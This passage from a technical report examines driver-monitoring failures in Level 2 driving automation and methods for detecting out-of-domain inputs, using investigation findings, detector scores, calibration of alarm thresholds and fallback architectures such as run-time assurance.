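He spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen but got no alert, because an alert required 5 unbroken seconds of looking away from the road and each glance back restarted the count. The NTSB judged those glances too short for him to recognise the stationary Honda as a hazard. The module nevertheless classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

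A stricter limit on single glances might not have caught the pattern either. NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car electronics recommend that no single glance away from the road last more than 2 seconds, and each of his glances away was shorter. The problem was that he looked away so often and looked at the road so little in between. A timer that resets with any brief look at the road hardly limits the share of time a driver spends looking away.

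To earn a top safety rating from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), a new car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than 3 seconds at once. It must also detect repeated short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

The NTSB put the San Antonio driver's total at 14 to 20 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's 10. It added the 4 seconds in the table to two longer glances, which had set off alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each of those had lasted at least 5 seconds, and perhaps 8, depending on which alert the car recorded. The low total is therefore 4 + 5 + 5 and the high one 4 + 8 + 8. (The first long glance began 34 to 37 seconds before impact, so the total covers slightly more than half a minute.)

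The two long glances alone total at least 10 seconds within one 30-second period, so under Euro NCAP's rule the driver could have reached the limit at least 8 seconds before impact. None of his later recorded looks at the road was long enough to reset the count, so he would still have counted as distracted when he looked back at the screen.

However, this assumes that he never looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two long glances, which the module's data can't confirm because it covers only the last 5 seconds. If he did look for that long, the count would have restarted at the second glance and might have reached 10 only just before the crash, or not at all. Euro NCAP's 3-second limit on a single glance is the surer improvement, because it would have brought the second alert forward by 2 to 5 seconds.

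An earlier alert might not have saved anyone. The driver got an alert 8 seconds before the crash and was looking at the screen again within 3 seconds.

### A phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windshield throughout the last 5 seconds, but she did not brake or steer. An image from 2 seconds before impact shows a rectangular object in her left hand. Investigators suspected it was a phone and tested whether the system would have detected it.

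They put a driver in another Mach-E in the same position and asked him to look in turn at markers on the windshield, markers on top of the dashboard, and a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The system correctly classified looks at the dashboard as off the road, but consistently classified looks at the phone as looks at the windshield. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without getting an alert.

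To tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it, the system would have to detect the phone itself or the way the driver is holding it. A more precise estimate of gaze direction would not help, because the direction is the same in both cases. Euro NCAP's criteria already include detecting a phone held near the top of the wheel.

In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car, and that Ford improve its own. The monitor should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over a longer period, and should detect whether they are looking at the road or at something in front of it. It should also time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away.

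### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA has examined far more crashes than the NTSB, though in less depth. It opened an investigation into Autopilot in 2021, after the crashes into emergency vehicles, and turned it into a fuller study called EA22002 in June 2022. Staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. They excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off.

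NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering.

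Detailed records existed for 143 of the front-end crashes. In 109 of those, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it would have been visible for 5 seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for 10 seconds or more. Investigators could also establish how the driver reacted in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

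These figures show that the monitor often counted drivers as supervising when they weren't, since NHTSA found that the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time. The figures can't be used to estimate how much Autopilot added to the risk, because drivers without automation also hit things they had time to see, and NHTSA gave no matching figure for them.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it monitored drivers weakly while letting them use Autopilot very freely. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched off its own steering if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed steering. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. That finding undercuts its position in 2020, when it gave drivers'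 attentiveness as a reason not to verify carmakers' safeguards.

### The recall and its follow-up

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023 and accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- Larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.
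- Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
- Stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways.
- An optional setting under which a driver who overrides the steering also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably.
- A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

The third item is Tesla's response to the use of Autopilot on roads with junctions. It requires more of the driver on those roads but does not restrict where the driver can use Autopilot.

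A driver using Autopilot can get a strike by letting a warning escalate or by triggering warnings often. After three strikes, the car forces Autopilot off, which is called a "strikeout". After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available, the driver is suspended from Autopilot for a week.

By the end of March 2024, Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 cars it recalled, or about 90%. By the end of 2025 it had updated 2,007,492, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit would probably go so quickly. But a completed recall means only that the car has the new software, and NHTSA soon doubted that the software was enough.

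On April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were front-end collisions and the rest belonged to the other two groups. The count is hard to interpret without the distance driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

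In NHTSA's own tests with the cabin camera obscured, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA also objected that the optional setting was off by default in recalled cars and that drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring too. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to RQ24009.

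### How drivers adapt to reminders

A reminder may work in a short test but lose its effect as drivers get used to it. IIHS and MIT's AgeLab tested for this by giving 14 people a 2020 Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. They drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings.

On average, the drivers responded to the first reminder in about 3 seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated beyond it. Between the first week and the fourth, the drivers needed 26% more first reminders per 1,000 miles, while escalations fell by 64% as they learned to respond.

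Video also showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers more often looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things during the alerts and in the 10 seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. IIHS concedes that the effect on safety is hard to measure because each lapse may have been shorter, and 14 drivers are too few to draw conclusions about crashes.

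Sixteen of the escalations ended in a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of them. Losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip evidently didn't deter that person. Tesla later introduced a week-long suspension, which is a heavier penalty for this kind of driver. It would have much less effect on the other drivers, who rarely let a warning escalate.

Volvo's Pilot Assist produced similar behaviour. After a month of using it, drivers in an early study of 10 people were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures are from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), as corrected after IIHS found errors in how researchers had coded the video.

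A larger study followed 29 people in three groups that used different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups did so more in the second half of the month. From the beginning, members of the third group were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, even though their version had updated attention reminders.

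The researchers could not tell whether the software made any difference, because they had also begun recruiting people who drove a lot on highways. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that frequent highway driving, where the system performs well, may have led the third group to relax sooner.

Drivers can also continue to think of their car as self-driving even when it monitors them fairly strictly. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) covers about 600 regular users of three systems. Users of Super Cruise, which had both a gaze camera and a lockout, were the most likely to be comfortable treating the car as self-driving, while users of ProPILOT Assist, which had neither, were by far the least likely. Super Cruise's hands-free design, and advertisements that showed drivers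 clapping along to a song, may have influenced users more than the monitoring did.

About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had switched off and would not restart, although some of them were confusing a brief suspension with a lockout. Most people in the survey accepted the idea of lockouts and, once they knew the purpose, said lockouts would make them feel safer.

Carmakers can also reduce inattention by giving drivers more to do. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. Owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The owners may not behave as they said they would. The NTSB favours the approach but notes that the benefit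 is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise also allows these corrections, but neither Ford driver was making any before the 2024 crashes.

### Sleeping drivers and federal action in 2026

The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024, and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write the standards alone. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025. The NTSB then closed the old recommendations and replaced them with the requirement it proposed in March 2026.

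Progress on impaired drivers has also been slow. A November 2021 law gave the Department of Transportation three years to require all new passenger cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It missed the deadline, and its published plan was to finish analysing the comments by November 2026, with no date for a rule.

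People kept filming Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep. NBC News found 43 such videos, 17 of them from 2026. In September, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited them in a letter to the transportation secretary (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards perform when something interferes with the cabin camera's view. Two years earlier, the agency had tested Autopilot with the camera obscured, and the result was one of its reasons for doubting the recall.

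Videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep, and some may be staged, but police have found cases too. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* that in November 2026 officers in Ottawa charged the driver of a Model Y that was using Full Self-Driving (FSD). The driver's eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel, and the penalty was 490 Canadian dollars.

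European approval of FSD came before the congressman's letter. The approval was based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). If the file stays sealed, outside researchers can't check what it contains about driver monitoring.

NHTSA has two open investigations of FSD. One, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and crashes. The other, which the agency stepped up in March 2026, concerns how the system handles poor visibility. Neither focuses on whether drivers are awake and watching. RQ24009 examines Tesla's attention safeguards, but NHTSA defined it to cover Autopilot and exclude FSD.

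## Detecting out-of-domain inputs at run time

A system can leave its validated conditions even while an attentive driver is watching the road. Fog may become thicker than any in the camera's tests, or an object that was not in the training data may appear. Run-time monitors check the system's inputs for such changes. Some compare measurements such as speed, light level or altitude with written limits. Others score how much an input differs from the training data. The two kinds often give different results, and each can catch failures that the other misses.

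### Written limits and unfamiliar data

Dario and colleagues built both kinds of monitor for an aircraft system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The system's ODD sets ranges for six quantities that describe the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its tilt. For example, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll must be no more than 10 degrees either way. The written-limits monitor rejects an image if any quantity is out of range, using position and tilt data that would come from instruments other than the camera.

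Engineers can verify and certify rules this simple, but a rule works only if something measures the condition. The same ODD requires clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor checked neither because the images had no weather records.

The other monitor uses only the picture. It calculates the picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). If any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, the monitor rejects the picture.

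An input can satisfy every written condition and still be unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would not violate any sensible written condition, but neural networks often become highly uncertain when given such unfamiliar inputs. The robot should carry on, since the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions.

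An input can also be familiar to a model but outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 training images, of which only 7,868, or about 64%, were inside the ODD. The other 36% would have been familiar to a model trained on the full set, but the researchers removed them before training.

These mismatches arise because an ODD is defined by conditions that people can name and measure, but the training set contains only the examples someone managed to collect. Careful data collection can reduce the mismatches but can't eliminate them.

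The way live data differ from training data also matters. In covariate shift, familiar things look different, as when a model trained on daytime images runs at night. Semantic shift means that new kinds of things appear, such as a road sign introduced after training. A classifier may still recognise a known sign in the dark, but it can't correctly name a sign that isn't among its possible answers.

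### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Researchers designed most detectors for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given an input x, the network calculates a number f_y(x), called a logit, for each class y. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1.

The simplest score is the largest of those numbers, the maximum softmax probability. *Igeood* (2022) writes it as

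$$s(x)=\max_y \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A monitor flags the input if the score s(x) is at or below a threshold, meaning that no class stands out. The score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this method, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat. But the 2016 paper also warned against treating the score as a direct measure of confidence.

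One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In a two-class classifier, logits of 10 and 4 give a maximum probability of 0.998, and so do logits of 5 and −1, although the evidence for the winning class is much weaker in the second case.

The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

An input's energy is roughly its largest logit with the sign reversed, so a familiar input should have a low (strongly negative) energy. In the two-class example, the energies are about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows the same effect with real images. A normal image and one from a different dataset had nearly identical softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

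*TriScore* (2026) points out that training can bias energy scores by giving some classes generally larger logits, even when an input contains no stronger evidence for them. An unfamiliar input that resembles one of those classes may then look normal. *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before calculating the energy.

Other detectors use the network's features, the internal numbers from which it works out its answer. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features z are from the centre of the nearest class:

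$$M(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how much the features usually vary and how they vary together. The score divides by the usual variation, so a departure counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a departure of 3 units adds 9 to the score for the first and only 1 for the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calculates such a score at each layer of the network and combines the results. The method assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud (a Gaussian distribution), which may not be true.

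Nearest-neighbour distance drops that assumption. It compares the input with individual training examples:

$$r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

The nearest-neighbor score is the straight-line distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, after scaling all feature vectors to the same length. Using, say, the tenth closest example instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to one odd training image. The system has to store the training features and search them for every input. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), modern software can do an approximate search in milliseconds, even among billions of images.

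Reconstruction error uses a separate network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress training images and rebuild them. If the input has n pixels and the rebuilt version of pixel x_i is x̂_i, the score is

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only training images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Hodge and colleagues note that the reconstruction score is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance helps.

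An autoencoder that takes only the image as input can't detect how the main model is processing it. The other four scores depend on values the main model produces, so an alarm may mean that the input is unusual or that the model has processed an ordinary one incorrectly. Dario and colleagues therefore class these four scores as monitors of the model, although most papers call them out-of-distribution detectors.

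### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into an alarm, engineers usually score normal inputs that they kept out of training and choose a threshold that accepts a fixed share of them, often 95%. The other 5% are false alarms. A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more out-of-distribution inputs through.

A common measure of a detector is its false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs it accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. The name is confusing because "positive" here means normal, so a false positive is a missed OOD input. In most discussions of alarms, it would be a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues want developers to write requirements that fix one error rate and set a target for the other, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

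The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a single threshold, but this means it also includes performance at thresholds that no engineer would use. Hodge and colleagues think a low rate of missed inputs matters more for safety than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

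Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. Suppose an engineer scores 999 normal inputs that were not used to build the detector, and sets the threshold at the 50th strangest score. If the next normal input comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the 50 strangest, and so sets off a false alarm, is at most 5%. This limit holds for any score, however crude.

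The guarantee limits only false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and catch almost nothing. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all normal inputs. If a sixth of them come from night driving, a 5% rate overall could mean 1% by day and 25% at night. Finally, the guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the later ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A fleet that drives more at night after calibration breaks that condition, even if night driving is within its ODD.

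### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is out of domain, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are out of domain and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real.

This would count as a good detector in most papers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare out-of-domain inputs are, so it can't reveal the problem. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the same detector would produce about 5,400 false alarms an hour.

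An obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, and each run of frames were either entirely in or entirely out of the domain, the gain would be large:

| Alarms required in a row | Real events caught | Normal runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.25% | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.0125% | 85% |

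Successive video frames are not independent. If low sun on a wet road sets off a false alarm, the scene will look much the same a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose that a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of recurring in the next. Three in a row then occur in about 4% of normal runs (5% × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 0.0125% if the frames were independent. Even if the detector kept flagging every real event it had caught in the first frame, only about 2.2% of the triple alarms would be real.

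Spacing the frames further apart makes them less alike, but a car at motorway speed travels a long way while the monitor collects them. Hodge and colleagues describe methods that test a sliding window of data as a sequence, which makes better use of the frames. Engineers can also require monitors that use different evidence, such as a rain sensor and an image score, to agree before raising an alarm, because a patch of glare is less likely to trigger both. The combined system would then miss any event that only one monitor can detect.

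### Tests on runways and roads

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. Two were the written-limits and image-statistics monitors. The third recorded the ranges of the model's internal values for correct detections during training, and rejected any result whose values fell outside them. The runway detector, a small version of the widely used model YOLOv5, made an error on 20.2% of the images. The researchers used a strict standard, counting a result as an error if the predicted outline did not closely match the runway.

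The first three columns below are percentages of all images. The last follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Written limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

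Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and they mostly caught different ones. But they also threw out 31.1% of all images unnecessarily, which is about 39% of those the model had handled correctly.

The last column is more discouraging. A monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in 20.2% of its rejections, and the written-limits and image-statistics monitors barely did better. With all three monitors in use, the error rate among accepted images was 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% with no monitor. Most of the reduction in errors came from the system handling fewer images. The monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance, but it also missed four-fifths of the errors.

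This test is somewhat unfair to written limits, which are meant to keep the system in conditions where there is evidence for it. Rejecting an image from outside the ODD counts against the monitor in the table if the model would have handled the image correctly, even though the engineers wanted it rejected. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, but they still conclude that such monitors currently reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

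In a second experiment, the researchers altered the same images with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness. The written-limits monitor couldn't have detected these changes, since the aircraft's position was the same. The image-statistics monitor did very well on some alterations, but often by rejecting nearly everything. With the mildest noise, the model was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the monitor caught all of those errors while rejecting practically every image. With a medium level of frosted blur, which evidently changed the four statistics much less, the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of images and missed them on 32.7%.

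The monitor of the model's internal values did worst under the heaviest noise, as did the model itself. The model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The noise that caused the model's errors also distorted the internal values the monitor relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the written limits first, then the image, and the model's internal values last.

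A 2026 driving benchmark compared nine detectors on simulated and real road images. The researchers added three kinds of weather and four kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes to an image designed to make a model fail. Detectors that measure distance in feature space did best and most consistently, and those that estimate the density of the training data did almost as well. Reconstruction-based detectors were less reliable, especially against attacks. This matters because earlier research on driving had often tested only reconstruction methods.

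A master's thesis done with Volvo Cars also supports using distance from the training data to detect out-of-domain inputs. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, Chen and Wang (2025) found that object detection got worse as images moved further from the training data in feature space. They worked entirely in a driving simulator, so the finding may not carry over to real roads.

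Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several scores computed from a classifier's outputs and gradients, in which no score performed best on every dataset and model. Maximum softmax probability, the oldest of them, did best overall, even though the energy score had outperformed it in the paper that introduced energy. A maker therefore can't assume that a detector ranked highly in a published comparison will suit a particular camera, model and road network.

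### Deriving the domain from data

If the written domain and the training data don't match, one response is to calculate the domain from the data. Christensen and colleagues do this for systems whose conditions can be expressed as a list of numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. Each recorded state x_i gets a bell-shaped function α_i(x), which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. They combine these functions into one measure of how strongly a new state x belongs:

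$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The value α(x) is high if the state x is very close to one recorded state or moderately close to several. A state is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Because α(x) falls gradually as the system drifts away from the recorded states, a monitor can give a warning before the system leaves the domain.

A simpler approach is to draw the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded state. But the hull also contains any gap in the middle of the data, such as a combination of speed and altitude that no aircraft has flown. Christensen and colleagues tested this by cutting a region out of the data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the missing region, while their method accepted 4.2%. That figure fell to 0.55% when they also supplied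 points from the region as examples of what to exclude.

The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration, allowing up to 10% false exclusions, and the results show how much the guarantee depends on exchangeability. The true domain was known for both the vertical and the horizontal part of the collision-avoidance system. At the calibrated thresholds, the method rejected about 41% of the test states inside the vertical domain and 54% of those inside the horizontal one. These rates did not violate the guarantee, which covered only new states from the same source as the recorded ones. The researchers had spread half of the test states evenly across the permitted ranges and slightly beyond, and the recorded states did not cover large parts of those ranges. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were truly inside the domain.

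When the goal is to keep a system within its validated conditions, rejecting regions with no data is arguably the right error to make. But a domain derived this way shows only where data exist, not whether the system was safe there, so any dangerous states in the records become part of the domain. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer their method as a supplement to expert judgement. The method is also much harder to apply to camera images, which can't be reduced to a short list of measured quantities.

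Other methods try to predict when a system is about to leave its ODD. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* trains a monitor to do this from sequences of observations, then refines it using counterexamples, which are cases the monitor gets wrong. The paper defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the model doesn't endanger the system, and it tests the method on a case from autonomous driving. Hodge and colleagues describe a related method for ships, in which a simulated copy of the vessel predicts its next state and an autoencoder checks whether that state is out of distribution. An early warning gives the system more time to respond, but the prediction adds a second source of error.

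### Novelty or error

Developers can improve a detector by tuning it on examples of inputs it should reject, but they have to choose those examples. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an energy detector tuned this way is equivalent, at its theoretical best, to a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen examples. If the training data are road scenes and the examples are all photographs of animals, the detector learns to tell roads from animals. It may also reject an overturned lorry, but the tuning doesn't ensure that it will.

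The missing-region test has the same limitation. Supplying points from the region cut the error from 4.2% to 0.55%, but the test points came from that region too. Christensen and colleagues warn that their method may fail to exclude an unsafe region that is absent from the examples. Hodge and colleagues likewise note that detectors in general can do well on known kinds of out-of-distribution data and poorly on new ones.

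In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should aim to catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is new. They also find novelty hard to define. When they raised the brightness of a standard set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the images became out of distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step, where accuracy was still 80%, would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

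One study tested the limits of novelty detection by simulating a perfect detector, which flagged exactly those test images known to come from outside the training distribution. It paired 27 sets of out-of-distribution images with two networks, for 54 tests. In 18 tests, the out-of-distribution images belonged to new classes, which should be the easiest case, since the network is always wrong about them. But in most of the 18, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images from within the training distribution. When the out-of-distribution images were altered versions of ordinary ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

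The proportion of errors missed could be far higher on a real road, because novel inputs are rare there. Suppose again that 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and that a classifier is wrong about all novel inputs and about 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 inputs, it would make 100 errors on novel inputs and 4,995 on ordinary ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch about 2% of the errors.

Novelty also can't show which of two models will fail, because a monitor that measures only how new a scene is would treat both alike. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a vehicle completely blocks the road, a situation missing from the benchmark used for training. One driving model slowed down and stopped, while another often kept its speed and crashed.

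Guérin and colleagues rightly argue that a monitor meant to catch errors should be evaluated on how well it detects errors, rather than how well it detects novel inputs. They ranked six existing methods on each measure, and the two rankings differed. They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to teach the monitor what normal inputs look like using only the training examples that the model gets right. For one type of monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no increase in false alarms.

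But aiming at errors doesn't remove the problem of unknown conditions, because developers can measure how well a monitor catches errors only in situations that somebody has collected and labelled. In the runway tests, the monitor of internal values rejected far fewer correct results than the other two on ordinary images, but it caught hardly any of the errors under heavy noise. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that the right answers are often unavailable once a system is in service, so operators watch for changes in the data instead, which again means looking for novelty rather than errors.

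Detecting novel inputs also matters apart from predicting errors, because the test evidence doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions. If the system performs well in those conditions, an error monitor may not raise an alarm. A maker who wants to keep a system within its validated conditions therefore needs separate alarms for novel inputs and likely errors.

### What a detector adds to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Hodge and colleagues reviewed detectors from the point of view of engineers who write safety cases, and they see uses for detectors well before a system goes into service. A detector can reveal parts of the ODD that the training data hardly cover, so that developers can collect more data or narrow the ODD. Release criteria can also include how often unfamiliar inputs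 occur in testing and how accurately the detector finds them.

Once a system is in service, a detector can show whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Conditions may change suddenly, as when the lighting fails in a robot's warehouse, or slowly, as when crops grow around a farm robot. The detector can pick up slow changes only by comparing whole batches of data over weeks. Such changes may require developers to retrain the model and the detector and to revise the safety case.

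A detector's accuracy does not measure the system's safety, though Hodge and colleagues find that some papers treat it as if it did. A detector that is right 99% of the time still makes 18 mistakes a minute at 30 frames a second. Whether any of them causes harm depends on the rest of the system, including what it does after an alarm, but most research examines only the effect on the model. An input can also be out of distribution and harmless, like the black ceiling.

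A monitor in a moving vehicle must always finish its calculation in time, but very few papers report even how long their detectors usually take, and fewer still report the worst case. Detectors also remain weakest on inputs that look almost like the training data but mean something different. Outside image analysis, developers lack standard tests for comparing detectors.

A detector that learns from data needs its own evidence that it works, because it was trained and tested under particular conditions and will fail on some inputs. Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because each would need a separate safety argument and its own operational design domain (ODD). Fixed limits on speed or altitude are much easier to justify, though they cover only the conditions they specify.

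## What the system does once it has left its domain

An alarm is useful only if there is something safer to do in the time left. The driver in San Antonio got an alert 8 seconds before the crash, and it changed nothing. A system's fallback options include stopping the vehicle and refusing to start.

### The options

Refusing to start is the safest option, because a human is still in control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets strict conditions for starting automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives on motorways without constant supervision. The function can start only if the driver is belted in and available to take over, the car's self-check finds no fault, and the weather allows it. The road must also be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Conditions can still change after these checks, for example if fog forms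 during the drive.

A warning is easy to build, but someone else has to act on it. It may be enough for a pilot who can abandon a landing, but it does little for a driver who has fallen asleep.

The system can also restrict itself by slowing down or offering fewer functions. Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system to adapt its speed to the road and the weather. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

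BlueCruise restricts itself by dropping from hands-free to hands-required mode. Regulation 157 forbids a similar step, in which the car automatically switches from automated lane keeping to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. This is probably because a driver who has just taken over may not realise how much the car is still doing.

If restriction isn't enough, the system can hand control to a human or to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. An automated vehicle's last resort is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state with as little risk as the situation allows. That risk may still be high if the vehicle can only stop in a traffic lane.

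### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, is a way to use a controller that nobody can prove safe. A high-performance controller, perhaps a neural network, runs the system in normal conditions. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the system is approaching an unsafe state. If a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance, a switch passes control to a backup. The backup may only brake or hold an aircraft level, but it is simple enough to verify by established methods.

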